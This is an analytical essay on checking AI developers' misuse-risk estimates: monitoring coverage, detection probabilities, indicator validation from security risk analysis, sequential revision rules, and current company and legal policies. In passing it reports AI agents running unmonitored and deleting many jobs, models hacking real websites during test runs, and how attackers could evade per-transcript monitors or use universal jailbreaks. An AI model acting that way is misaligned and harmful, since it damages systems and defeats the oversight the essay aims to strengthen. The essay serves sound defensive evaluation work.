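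Finding no cases rules out more misuse when d, the probability that the scan and the staff together recognise a real case, is higher. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of cases is 3/d, by the same reasoning as for years without an attack. That limit is about six if they recognise half of all cases, and 30 if they recognise one in ten. The limit on the number of cases that actually occurred is slightly lower. If d is one half and there were five real cases, the scan and the staff would miss all of them only 3% of the time.

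These figures assume that the scan misses cases independently, but a scan that grades transcripts one at a time could consistently miss everyone who is careful to spread their questions over many conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, explains that the requests behind a weapons project may look harmful only when someone reads them together. This is partly why Anthropic wants to store conversations with its most capable models for 30 days.

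An attacker among the red-teamers would also have been hard to recognise, because the other red-teamers were making the same requests. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 34 concerning transcripts in total. Even reading all 378 might not have revealed who was making the requests for their own purposes.

The red-teaming exercises could help Anthropic estimate d, because it knows whom it asked to request dangerous material. For example, if the exercises had produced 756 transcripts of such requests, the scan would have flagged half of them. As with planted test attempts, the estimate would be too high if real attackers are more discreet than the red-teamers.

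Even a perfect scan of these platforms would be a poor test of how often the public attempts misuse. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and ten of them try to build a weapon with it each year. At the same rate, 50,000 contractors would make 0.005 attempts a year. If the rate were a hundred times higher, there would still be about a 61% chance that no contractor made an attempt in a given year. Contractors also differ from the public because they know their employer may read their work, and few can have known that the classifiers were off. But the stolen API key shows that at least a few were willing to break the rules.

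Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument relies on the assumption behind Anthropic's February rating that a would-be attacker needs help over many weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that only one or a few obstacles may be stopping an attacker, and a single conversation might remove them. If so, the fact that most conversations were short is less reassuring, and Anthropic's conclusion depends more on how well the scan worked.

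### Why the rating rose

In its February report, Anthropic listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among its safeguards, but about 50,000 people had been exempt without Anthropic vetting them. Anthropic later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Although it found no clear misuse, it raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

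The February estimate therefore relied on a false assumption about who faced the safeguards. Correcting it did not require counting any harm. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and repairing the safeguard does not remove that concern.

Such a discovery can raise the hypothetical developer's estimate. With safeguards on for everyone, its model adds 0.01 successful attacks a year. If two of its ten attackers had an unguarded route, they would succeed 3% of the time instead of 0.6%, and the model would add about 0.06, which is over the limit of 0.05. If the developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that such a route exists, its overall estimate is about 0.012. If it then finds and closes one, and now thinks there is a 40% chance of another, its estimate rises to about 0.029, even though no attack has occurred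 and the known route is closed.

Because Anthropic's ratings have no numbers attached, nobody can say how large its own revision was.

The rating for novel weapons stayed at "low", with substantial uncertainty, but Anthropic changed its capability threshold for them. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The unchanged rating is therefore poor evidence that the models' abilities have stayed the same.

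### From one gap to others

The chance that some safeguard is off today depends on how often gaps open and how long they last. If they open independently at a rate of g a year and each lasts L years, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is

1 − e^(−gL).

With one new gap a year, each lasting eleven months, this chance is about 60%. If the developer found every gap within a day, the chance would be about 0.3%. A single discovery is weak evidence about g, but it shows that L can be nearly a year. Mowshowitz likewise worries less about individual mistakes than about how long they last and how much traffic they affect.

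The way a company discovers its failures is also evidence about the ones it has not discovered. The outside tip about the API key is one example. rud.is describes another, in which AI agents were running without monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic noticed only when one deleted a large number of jobs. Mowshowitz lists further cases. Staff investigating a model's odd behaviour discovered that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several model generations. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which models had hacked real websites, but Anthropic started that review only after events at OpenAI.

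No routine check promptly exposed the failure in any of these cases. If the checks miss most failures, the known ones are probably a small share of the total. Most of these examples do not involve biological misuse, so they are only indirect evidence about the classifiers. But misconfigured filters and forgotten instructions are ordinary mistakes that could affect any safeguard.

Fixing the known cases does not show that there are no others. Anthropic admits that it once believed it had removed almost all the errors that exposed models' private reasoning to the grading process during training, but then found more. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar pressed the company on whether it could affirm that the three hacking incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could confidently answer yes only if it knew how likely its review was to catch such an incident.

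These disclosures may also make Anthropic look worse than companies that search less or publish less. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have had no gaps, but they may also not have looked or have kept their findings private. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, and found the report moderately reassuring on the whole. A reader who had assumed there were no gaps should revise their estimate much more than he did.

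Outside review helps only if reviewers can look beyond the company's own account. METR's October review of a different part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Reviewers with the same access in February could have criticised Anthropic's argument about biological weapons but would have had little chance of discovering that the classifiers were off on platforms the report did not consider.

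### Measuring coverage

In its safeguards report of May 2025, the month the gap began, Anthropic discussed how it would continually monitor whether its safeguards were sufficient. One basic measurement is coverage, the share of exchanges that a safeguard has screened. A developer can calculate it by dividing the number of recorded classifier verdicts by the number of answers its models generated. On the human feedback platforms, coverage would have been zero from the first day.

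The safety case by Clymer and colleagues claims that safeguards stay in place for as long as the product is available. Coverage, the share of exchanges that are screened, could serve as a safety performance indicator for this claim. A developer might commit to treating the claim as false if coverage on any platform falls below 99.9% for a day. It has to measure each platform separately because a gap on one may barely change the overall figure. If a company handled 50 billion exchanges in eleven months and left 133 million unscreened, its overall coverage would still be 99.7%, which could pass for normal variation.

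The two counts also have to come from different systems. If the developer counts answers using the classifier's own log, both counts will omit traffic that never reaches the classifier, and coverage will appear to be 100%. The developer cannot rely on its list of known risks to decide which platforms to include, since Anthropic's February report had left out the human feedback platforms. A safer method is to start from the computers that run the models and account for every answer they produce.

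Even without measuring coverage, someone could have noticed that the platforms produced no alerts. The retrospective scan flagged 1,197 transcripts over about 48 weeks, or roughly 25 a week. If the classifiers had flagged requests at a similar rate, a week without alerts would have been very unlikely. Red-teaming comes in bursts, so one such week might have occurred even with working classifiers, but several months without an alert from people paid to request dangerous material should have prompted a check.

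Another simple test is to send a request that the classifier should block and check whether it does. If Anthropic had done this daily from an ordinary contractor's account, it could have found the gap within a day. The same request sent through the public service, without the internal flag, would have been blocked. Test requests therefore have to follow the same route as real users' requests, including any exemptions.

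Reading a small sample of traffic would also have revealed that the classifier was not running, even at a sampling rate much too low for finding a rare attacker. rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitors for misbehaviour by its own models read only 0.2% of some internal traffic, including the part where recent cyber incidents happened. At that rate, the chance of sampling any part of an incident that lasts ten exchanges is about 2%. But the same rate applied to 133 million exchanges would give a sample of 266,000, far more than anyone would need to notice that a classifier had never run.

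Finding gaps quickly also matters because a later scan can cover only stored conversations. If a service stores conversations for 30 days and its developer discovers an eleven-month gap, the developer can no longer check the first ten months.

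## Indicator checks on expert estimates in security risk analysis

Analysts who assess the security of computer systems have to estimate how often attacks will succeed, and because they lack data, they usually ask experts. In 2010, Ligaarden, Refsdal and Stølen, three researchers in Norway, checked such estimates against a client's records as part of a commercial risk analysis. In their report, *Experiences from Using Indicators to Validate Expert Judgments in Security Risk Analysis* (2012), they explain that the estimates need checking because they are subjective and depend on the experts' competence, training and experience.

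### Twenty-eight estimates

The client had to comply with a business objective, and the analysis was meant to find out what could prevent this. Two analysts worked with three experts who represented the client. Ligaarden (2013), in *A Framework for Analyzing and Monitoring the Impact of Dependencies on Quality*, describes six steps:

1. The experts estimated the likelihoods of the security risks.
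2. The analysts proposed indicators that could be used to check the estimates.
3. At a meeting with the analysts, the experts rejected some indicators and modified others, and the group added new ones.
4. The analysts wrote a validation criterion for each estimate, predicting the values its indicators would have if the estimate was right.
5. The experts collected the values from the client's organisation.
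6. The team compared the values with the predictions and adjusted two of the 28 estimates.

The whole analysis took about 485 hours, not counting the experts' work between meetings or the writing of the report.

Suppose an expert estimates that intruders log on with stolen passwords four times a year, and that employees report half of these cases. As a validation criterion, the analysts could predict at most five reports a year. If the expert is right, there is less than a 2% chance of six or more. If intruders actually log on 12 times a year, the chance is about 55%, so the check would catch this threefold error slightly more than half the time. Like a safety performance indicator, the criterion links a measurement to a claim before anyone sees the data.

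### Missing, indirect and uncertain values

The client could not supply values for several indicators. According to Ligaarden, an organisation's data are often scattered, and few people, if any, know about all of them. He suggests finding out what historical data exist, and who is responsible for them, before choosing indicators.

An organisation sometimes knows how many break-ins it had but not how many began with a stolen password. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) proposes using such totals to constrain estimates. If there were ten break-ins last year, the estimates for the different methods should add up to about ten, even if nobody can check them individually.

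The analysts also found it hard to predict the values of indicators only indirectly related to an estimate, and incidents that are difficult to observe typically had only indirect indicators. In the password example, suppose employees report only one in ten cases. The analysts should then expect 0.4 reports a year if the expert is right and 1.2 if the true rate is three times higher. If they reject the estimate when they receive three or more reports in a year, they will catch a threefold error only about 12% of the time.

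Some values were also less accurate than others, and two estimates could not be validated because the values were too uncertain. Ligaarden recommends checking each estimate with several independent indicators. Two independent indicators that each catch an error 55% of the time will together catch it about 80% of the time, although they also raise more false alarms. The improvement would be much smaller if both indicators were counts from the same incomplete log.

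### What two adjustments out of 28 show

The small number of adjustments might mean that the experts were good at estimating or that the checks were bad at finding errors. Nobody could validate two of the estimates, but suppose the other 26 all had a usable check. If two were wrong and the checks caught every error, there would be two adjustments. There would also be about two if 20 were wrong and the checks caught one error in ten, as in the example with few reports. Even if all 26 were right, checks that wrongly rejected one estimate in 13 would lead to two adjustments on average.

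The checks also warrant caution because the experts helped choose the indicators after giving their estimates and may already have known roughly what the records contained. If they had based an estimate on the same records, a match would show only that they remembered the records correctly, and the records could still have missed most of the incidents.

To find out how good the checks are, the analysts could calculate how often each criterion would catch an estimate that was wrong by a factor of three or ten. They could also plant errors, as Murray and colleagues did when they gave a reviewer three false probabilities. Suppose someone secretly adds ten wrong estimates to the list before the analysts write the criteria. If the checks catch nine, they probably catch at least 60% of errors of that size, and making only two adjustments would suggest that the experts estimated well. If the checks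 catch none, they probably catch fewer than 26%, and the two adjustments would be little evidence about the other estimates.

Analysts can test the experts separately with questions that have known answers. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a procedure in which security experts answer questions such as how many new types of ransomware appeared in the last year. Each expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the answer with high probability, and the analysts give more weight to experts who do well. If an expert's ranges usually miss, a weak check that found nothing wrong is not enough reason to trust that expert. But good answers about the whole industry don't guarantee good estimates for one client. The most direct evidence would be a count of the client's incidents over the following years, at least for types of incident that happen often and get noticed.

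### Computing a likelihood from indicators

Analysts can calculate a likelihood estimate from indicators instead of using them to check a finished estimate. In *Employing key indicators to provide a dynamic risk picture*, Refsdal and Stølen (2009) propose three steps for this. Analysts map how an attack could unfold, choose indicators for its stages, and write a formula that turns the indicators into likelihoods, so the estimates change whenever the indicators do.

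Their example is an invented hospital that wants to keep intruders from corrupting patient records. An intruder first has to reach a terminal in the office area. The analysts expect one intruder a day while a door's lock is broken. Otherwise they expect ten a year for each second that the doors stay open after someone passes through. If the doors stay open for K₁ seconds and locks were broken for K₂ of the last 2,160 hours (three months), the number of intruders per year is

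f = 365 × K₂/2160 + 10 × K₁ × (1 − K₂/2160).

With K₁ = 17 and K₂ = 8, this gives 171. The intruder may then log on with an employee's password. The analysts assume that the probability of this rises from 1%, if everyone follows the password rules, to 70% if all 200 passwords are both weak and old:

p = 0.01 + 0.69 × (K₆ + K₇)/400,

where K₆ is the number of weak passwords and K₇ the number of old ones. With 61 weak and 72 old passwords, p is about 0.24, so there should be about 41 such log-ons a year.

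The hospital can also count these log-ons more directly. Each time employees log on, the system shows them the time of their last log-on and asks whether it was them. They answered no five times in three months, which implies 20 a year, half as many as the other calculation gave.

Doctors check a sample of records for errors to provide the direct estimate for corrupted records. The hospital has 2,500 records with an average age of five years, so the analysts multiply the share with errors by 500 to get a yearly rate. The estimate from the earlier stages assumes that 15% of intruders who get into the database corrupt records, and it counts intruders who find a terminal left logged in. The table compares the results at the time of the first analysis with those from the later indicator values.

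| Events per year | First analysis | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders reaching a terminal | 162 | 171 |
| Log-ons with an employee's password, calculated from doors and passwords | 23 | 41 |
| The same log-ons, calculated from employees' answers | 24 | 20 |
| Corruption by intruders, calculated from the earlier stages | 3 to 4 | 6 to 7 |
| Corruption by intruders, calculated from the doctors' sample | 5 | 15 |

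(The paper gives the later range for corruption as 1 to 7, but its own figures imply 6 to 7.)

The close agreement in the first analysis is weak evidence for the formulas, because the analysts chose them to reproduce the experts' initial estimates. A change in the indicators is a stronger test, and after it the results in both pairs disagree, so at least one formula or measurement must be wrong. Employees may be confirming log-ons without looking at the time, for instance, or the analysts may have overestimated how much weak passwords help intruders.

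Chance can also explain some of the disagreement. The later figure of 15 a year is based on finding errors in 3% of the sampled records. If the doctors checked 100 records and found three with errors, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 43 a year, which includes 6 or 7.

Refsdal and Stølen sketch a way to turn such comparisons into a measure of confidence in the whole analysis. The measure could use the number of likelihoods with conflicting estimates or the average size of the conflicts. Likelihoods that analysts cannot calculate in two ways, such as two of the four in the hospital, should not affect it. Confidence should rise if the estimates stay consistent while the indicators change. Where two estimates conflict, the analysts should prefer the one that fits the rest of the analysis better, unless they have other reasons to doubt it. For the log-ons this favours 41, since 20 would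 imply only three or four cases of corruption a year, even further from the doctors' estimate of 15.

This measure would show how consistent the estimates are with each other, but consistent estimates could all be too low. If intruders avoided accounts whose owners were likely to notice, and changed records in ways that doctors would overlook, both direct counts would miss them.

Researchers already use similar functions for AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the indicator is the difficulty of the hacking tasks that a model can solve, and experts estimated the probability that an attacker with such a model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. Only seven experts answered every question, and some understood the questions differently. Murray and colleagues extended the approach to whole risk models. For one kind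 of ransomware attack, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason. These functions show what the experts believe a test score implies. Someone has to compare the estimates with a separate count to find out whether the experts are right, as the hospital did with its log-ons.

Such a count could also gradually replace the experts' figures. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a model of how well security controls work. The model starts from experts' pooled estimates and narrows them as observations come in. The pooling preserves disagreement among the experts, which shows where data are most needed.

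### Later checks with tests and logs

Checking the estimates on a list can't reveal a risk that the list leaves out. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Testing for Validating and Correcting Security Risk Models*, Erdogan, Seehusen and colleagues (2016) analysed the risks of a financial web application and a mobile financial application, then tested the software. In both cases they found vulnerabilities that the risk analysis had missed. They revised likelihoods for the web application and added the new vulnerabilities to the model of the mobile one. They conclude that the models became more accurate. This is plausible, although such tests show what attackers could do but not how often they will try.

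Erdogan, Refsdal and colleagues (2017), in *A Method for Developing Algorithms for Assessing Cyber-Risk Cost*, had much less data on attacks. They built ten risk models for small and medium-sized European companies, using about 40 facts from 15 online sources, and filled many gaps with expert judgement. To validate a model, they run it on selected inputs and ask whether the results are plausible given existing data and expert judgement. Experts who supplied the inputs will probably find the results plausible too. Morali and Wieringa, in *Towards Validating Risk Indicators Based on Measurement Theory*, criticise a similar practice, asking stakeholders whether risk scales make sense, as subjective and prone to error. Erdogan, Refsdal and colleagues usefully recommend that the experts also estimate upper and lower limits for the final number of incidents, because a result outside these limits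 shows that their judgements conflict.

A comparison at a large financial company, with about 150,000 employees, produced more dramatic disagreements. Allodi and Massacci (2017), in *Security Events and Vulnerability Data for Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, compared its ratings of nine types of computer service with probabilities calculated from a month of security data. They assume that an attacker has working exploits for k of the company's V known vulnerabilities. If a system has Vₛ of these vulnerabilities, the chance that at least one exploit works on it is approximately

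1 − (1 − Vₛ/(V − k))ᵏ.

For example, if the company has 1,000 vulnerabilities, ten of them on one system, an attacker with eight exploits has about an 8% chance of having at least one that works on that system. Allodi and Massacci apply the formula separately to breaking in over the network and to taking control of the machine afterwards.

The two methods gave similar ratings to chat, database and remote-control services. But the company had given its highest ratings to login, email and file-sharing services, which were among the safest according to the calculation. The company had given a low rating to services that let one computer run procedures on another, though these had the highest calculated probability, at about one success in 20,000 attacks.

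Allodi and Massacci say this does not show their figures are closer to the truth, because there was no reliable record of actual break-ins to compare them with. Their formula also treats the attacker's exploits as a random selection, although they cite evidence that a small share of vulnerabilities accounts for most attacks. The figure of one in 20,000 is the chance that an attack succeeds once it arrives. Web servers received about 90% of the alarms and the remote-procedure services about 9%, so a ranking that included attack frequency could look quite different.

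Analysts can use data on actual attacks to tell which of two rankings is better. Allodi and Massacci cite research which found that fixing about a hundred vulnerabilities used by automated attack tools would reduce the risk from attempted attacks by 40%. Following the payment card industry's rule, which is based on severity scores, would reduce it by only 4% and require work on thousands of vulnerabilities.

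### Valid indicators

Ligaarden judges indicators by two standards, both adapted from a review of software metrics by Meneely and colleagues. An indicator has internal validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It has construct validity if the data collection method is suitable for measuring that quantity. The hospital's error rate fails the first standard because doctors will also find honest mistakes by staff, which have nothing to do with intruders. It also fails the second if the doctors merely skim the records.

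Both standards require a clear definition. Allodi and Massacci point out that there is no agreed way to measure the probability of an attack on an organisation. The share of network traffic that is malicious is close to zero, while the share of days with at least one attack is close to one. An AI developer could likewise accurately report both that attempted misuse occurs in a tiny share of conversations and that it occurs every day.

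Meneely and colleagues also discuss external validity, meaning that a metric is related to some outside quality, for example by predicting it. Ligaarden's indicators measure the likelihood or consequences of a risk directly, so he does not need this standard. A developer that infers the risk of a catastrophe from the number of jailbreaks needs it, but has no catastrophes to compare that number with.

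An indicator is non-exploitable if the people it measures cannot manipulate it to get the result they want. Ligaarden treats manipulation as one of many threats to construct validity and does not test for it separately. Manipulation deserves more attention in the case of AI developers, because a low misuse estimate can help justify a release.

### When the developer does the measuring

Much of the 2010 procedure would work for an AI developer. The developer could write a validation criterion for each part of its misuse estimate, calculate how large an error would have to be to fail the criterion, and make sure the necessary data will exist. This last step should be easier than it was for the Norwegian analysts, who depended on whatever records the client had kept, because a developer can build the logging into its product before release.

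It could also calculate the same quantity in two ways. Suppose its classifiers flag 200 users a year who ask for clearly dangerous help, and its red team's results suggest that 5% of them get past the safeguards. About ten users a year should then receive it. Reviewers read the conversations of a random tenth of all users and find four who received such help. They should have found about one, and the chance of finding four or more would be only 2% if the estimate were right. Given this discrepancy, the developer could check whether the classifiers miss many users, real attackers are better than the red team, or the reviewers are too quick to call an answer dangerous.

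The success rate of the 2010 estimates does not apply to a developer's misuse estimates. Those experts judged risks to an organisation they knew, partly from its history, while a developer has to predict the behaviour of strangers who can change their methods once they learn what the developer monitors.

An AI developer also has different incentives from the client in the 2010 analysis. A client that underestimates threats to its own business will suffer much of the harm, but if a developer underestimates misuse, most of the victims will be other people. The client's experts both provided the estimates and collected the data, but outside analysts wrote the criteria. An AI developer may choose the indicators, write the criteria, collect the data and decide what counts as misuse.

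A developer can improve its figures without making anyone safer, even unintentionally. If it trains its classifiers on the requests used to test them, the block rate will rise even if other dangerous requests still get through. If it moves reviewers to other work or narrows its definition of misuse, it will confirm fewer cases. Each of these decisions may have a good reason, so an outsider who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether the risk has changed.

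Someone other than the developer therefore has to control part of the measurement. An outside evaluator could keep the test requests secret, choose which conversations reviewers read, and plant test cases among them. Ligaarden describes a scheme for web services in which neither the provider nor the customers can be trusted to measure quality. The customers run the monitoring software and report to a trusted third party, which penalises providers that break their promises and gives customers an incentive to report honestly. Ordinary users of an AI model could report faults in the same way, but people who misuse it don't want to be counted. To count them, the evaluator would need access to the developer's logs and a way to confirm that the logs are complete.

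## Rules for revising the estimate, fixed in advance

An outside evaluator with full access to the logs can show that a figure is worse than the developer predicted, but cannot make the developer act on it. The developer may reply that the quarter was unusual, or that its rating always allowed for such a result. To rule out these replies, the developer can commit before release to a revision rule that states how it will change the estimate or the deployment if an indicator crosses a given value.

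### The parts of a rule

Suppose a developer claims that people make about ten serious attempts a quarter to attack hospitals with its model's help. Planted tests show that its staff detect about 40% of such attempts, so it expects to confirm four cases a quarter. A critic thinks people make 30 attempts, in which case staff should confirm about 12. The developer could publish the following rule.

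| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Confirmed attempts to attack hospitals, counting each campaign once |
| Threshold | Nine |
| Time window | One calendar quarter |
| Claim that falls | "People make about ten such attempts a quarter" |
| Action | Withdraw the misuse rating that relies on this claim, and limit hacking help to verified customers until a new rating is ready |
| Deadline | 30 days after staff confirm the ninth case |
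| Who decides | A named executive, who may act sooner or do more but cannot waive the rule |
| Who can check | An outside assessor who can read the case files and the logs |

Without a time window, even a correct claim would fail, because at four cases a quarter the ninth will probably arrive within a year. If the rule did not say which claim must be withdrawn, the developer could argue that its staff had become better at detecting attempts. It can check that explanation by planting tests again in the same quarter. Without a deadline, the developer could keep investigating until it replaced the model and the claim no longer applied.

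### False alarms and sequential tests

If the cases are independent, the chance of nine or more in a quarter is 2.1% at the developer's rate and 84% at the critic's. That is a good test for a single quarter, but the developer will apply it every quarter. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 8% over four quarters and about 35% over five years. Raising the trigger to 11 would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 1%, but if the critic is right, the rule would then trigger in only 65% of quarters.

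Sequential tests deal with this problem by adding up the evidence as it arrives. After *n* cases in *t* quarters, the likelihood ratio in favour of the critic is

3ⁿ × e^(−8t).

Each case triples the ratio, because the critic's rate is three times the developer's, and the ratio falls between cases. If the developer is right, the ratio has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching 50, however often people check it and however long the product stays on sale. A rule that triggers at 50 would require six cases by the end of the first month, 11 by the end of the first quarter, 19 after half a year or 33 after a full year. If the critic is right and staff update the ratio with every case, the rule will trigger after 2.3 to 2.9 months on average.

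This version can be slow to detect a later rise in misuse attempts, which matters for AI models. If the developer's estimate is right for two years and attempts then triple, the ratio will by then be so small that it would typically take more than a year and a half to climb to 50. Quality engineers avoid this by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then detects changes sooner, but it no longer has the lifetime guarantee, so the developer has to state how often it will accept a false alarm.

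Vaccine safety monitoring already works this way. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink combines health records from several large care providers, and analysts repeatedly check them for selected illnesses after people receive a new vaccine. They often use a sequential test that compares the expected rate of illness with whichever higher rate best fits the data, and they set a stricter threshold to compensate for choosing that rate from the data. In 2008, this monitoring pointed to extra fever-related seizures in small children after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The committee that advises on US vaccinations stopped preferring the combined vaccine to separate injections, and a later study estimated about one extra seizure per 2,300 doses.

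An alarm in this system leads to an investigation, since miscoded records or a badly chosen comparison rate may have caused it. An AI developer could likewise use a low trigger to start an investigation and a higher one to withdraw its estimate. The medical data are easier to interpret than the developer's would be, though, because patients don't try to hide their seizures and analysts know how many doses doctors gave.

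### How quickly a developer must act

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes three policies for responding to evidence. First, the developer releases its assistant only if the uplift model estimates that the risk is below the limit. Second, it keeps testing the safeguards after release, giving its red team months to look for vulnerabilities and money to buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as an attacker might. Third, if an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

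Because the trigger is the estimated risk, the developer has to respond to a rise in attempts as well as to a new jailbreak. But the developer can also avoid the trigger by lowering its estimate of an input that nobody can easily check, whereas a count of confirmed cases is harder to dispute.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. It stands for however long a developer cautiously expects to need. To test whether a month is short enough, they simulate a deployment in which novices begin their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. Each novice then continues from where they were, at the speed of someone with an unguarded model. (The published pseudo-code adds the earlier progress twice, an error that would overstate the risk.) With their chosen parameters, the yearly risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears.

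The developer has to both notice and fix the jailbreak within those three months. If it relied on something as slow as the sequential test above, which takes more than two months on average to detect a tripling of attempts, and then took a month to respond, it would probably be too late. It needs a faster indicator, such as its red team's searches for public jailbreaks.

Nor does the three-month figure carry over to other developers. The hypothetical developer in the uplift example has ten attackers a year, who each spend 50 days and normally make one day of progress in five. If a jailbreak removes the obstacle completely, someone who finishes *s* days later has made

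(50 − s)/5 + s = 10 + 0.8s

days of progress. The developer's limit corresponds to about 16.7 days of progress, so attackers who finish just over eight days after the jailbreak already exceed it. A one-month deadline would be much too long.

Even so, a single month without working safeguards would add only about 0.02 expected successes, bringing the total for the year to 0.03, below the limit of 0.05. The developer would therefore have broken its commitment only if the limit applies to the current rate rather than the yearly total, and a rule has to specify which. Clymer and colleagues plot the current rate, expressed per year.

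The paper is also inconsistent about when the month begins. In the summary, it begins when the developer sees the risk rising towards the limit, but in the full safety case, it begins when the risk is already above the limit. The second version would permit up to a month of unacceptable risk. The rest of the argument supports the first version, since it requires the developer to forecast the risk at least a month ahead, assuming the safeguards suddenly fail. The hypothetical developer could not pass that test with a one-month deadline, and would have to show that it can notice and fix a jailbreak in about a week.

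The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start, which is doubtful if the jailbreak is widely known. Newcomers would hardly affect the eight-day figure, because they also need 50 days, but they could shorten a delay of three months. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers hold drills before release to learn how fast they can respond. The recommendation does not cover attacks that take only a few days, and any deadline of this kind may be useless against them.

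### Dynamic safety cases

The owner of a dynamic safety case keeps it connected to live data and revises it throughout the product's life. For self-driving vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues divide this work into defining the indicators, collecting and analysing violations, and responding to them. The manufacturer may respond by correcting the safety case, repairing the software or restricting the vehicles, which can mean lowering their speed, banning them from certain areas or grounding the whole fleet. How soon the manufacturer must respond depends on how much the risk has risen and how many vehicles are on the road.

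AI developers could use a similar range of responses, such as adding identity checks, switching off one capability, limiting the model to vetted customers or withdrawing it. A rule is more credible if its first step is modest, because a developer that can respond only by withdrawing its main product will look hard for reasons not to.

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, also requires manufacturers to record which version of a system each measurement came from, and to reconsider the indicators whenever they update the software. In the hospital example, if a better classifier raises the detection probability from 40% to 60%, the developer should expect six confirmed cases a quarter even though attackers' behavior has not changed. The trigger of nine cases would then produce a false alarm in 15% of quarters. To bring that rate back to about 2%, the developer would have to raise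 the trigger to 12. It should publish the formula for such adjustments in advance, since raising the trigger after cases have begun to accumulate would look like an attempt to avoid revising the estimate.

Ratiu and colleagues list eleven objections to their own scheme, including that analysts may take too long to find the cause of a violation and that a restriction may not be enough to prevent losses. They answer with monitors that test the indicators themselves, such as the monitor for unpredicted losses. An AI developer could check its jailbreak tests in the same way. If investigators confirm that several users obtained dangerous help in a quarter when the red team found no way past the safeguards, the developer should stop relying on the red team's results.

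### What companies and laws now require

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. The policy does not set a number of jailbreaks, bans or confirmed attacks that would require such an analysis.

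The policy does require Anthropic to discuss noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, and their implications for risk, in the next Risk Report. Anthropic did this for the classifier gap, but the policy doesn't specify how large a gap must be to change a rating. Anthropic does use numbers in its threshold for automated research, which refers to a doubling of the rate of AI progress and to models that could replace its researchers at no more than five times the cost.

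OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a revision rule. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI writes down why it considers the risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". One such condition could be "staff confirm nine attempts in a quarter". But the framework contains no such figure, and OpenAI does not promise to publish the conditions.

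For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the report's justification. Its examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, a new use that increases risk, and a serious incident. It also considers an update every six months, but regards one as unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A wave of attacks on an unchanged model might therefore not lead to a six-month update, although it could still count as undermining the justification.

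In September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases and said it was working on a framework to codify them, but the guidelines concern training runs, not misuse after release. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's protections at each stage from training to public release, including blocking safeguards and monitoring. Monitoring can supply the data for a revision rule, but the rule also has to specify which results would change the estimate.

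According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies, Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. A model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google could put a number on expected harm, but the definition doesn't include one. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more on quantitative benchmarks. Those benchmarks can show that a model has become more dangerous, but not that more people are misusing it.

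According to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, the EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include risk estimates. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their protections work.

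The Code's firmest numbers are deadlines for reporting harm. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A single incident triggers the duty to report, but only after serious harm has occurred, and the developer can report it without withdrawing any estimate.

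The heaviest duties in California's Senate Bill 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the website TensorFeed. The law requires these developers to publish a safety framework and, in a passage that METR quotes, to "implement, comply with" it. It does not set a level of misuse at which they must change their estimates, but a developer that put a numerical revision rule into its framework would have a legal duty to follow the rule, at least until it amended the framework.

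| Policy or law | What prompts a new assessment or report | Numerical trigger based on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A significantly more capable model, or the next scheduled Risk Report | None |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Evidence that undermines the justification, or the six-month check | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level | None in the levels that METR quotes |
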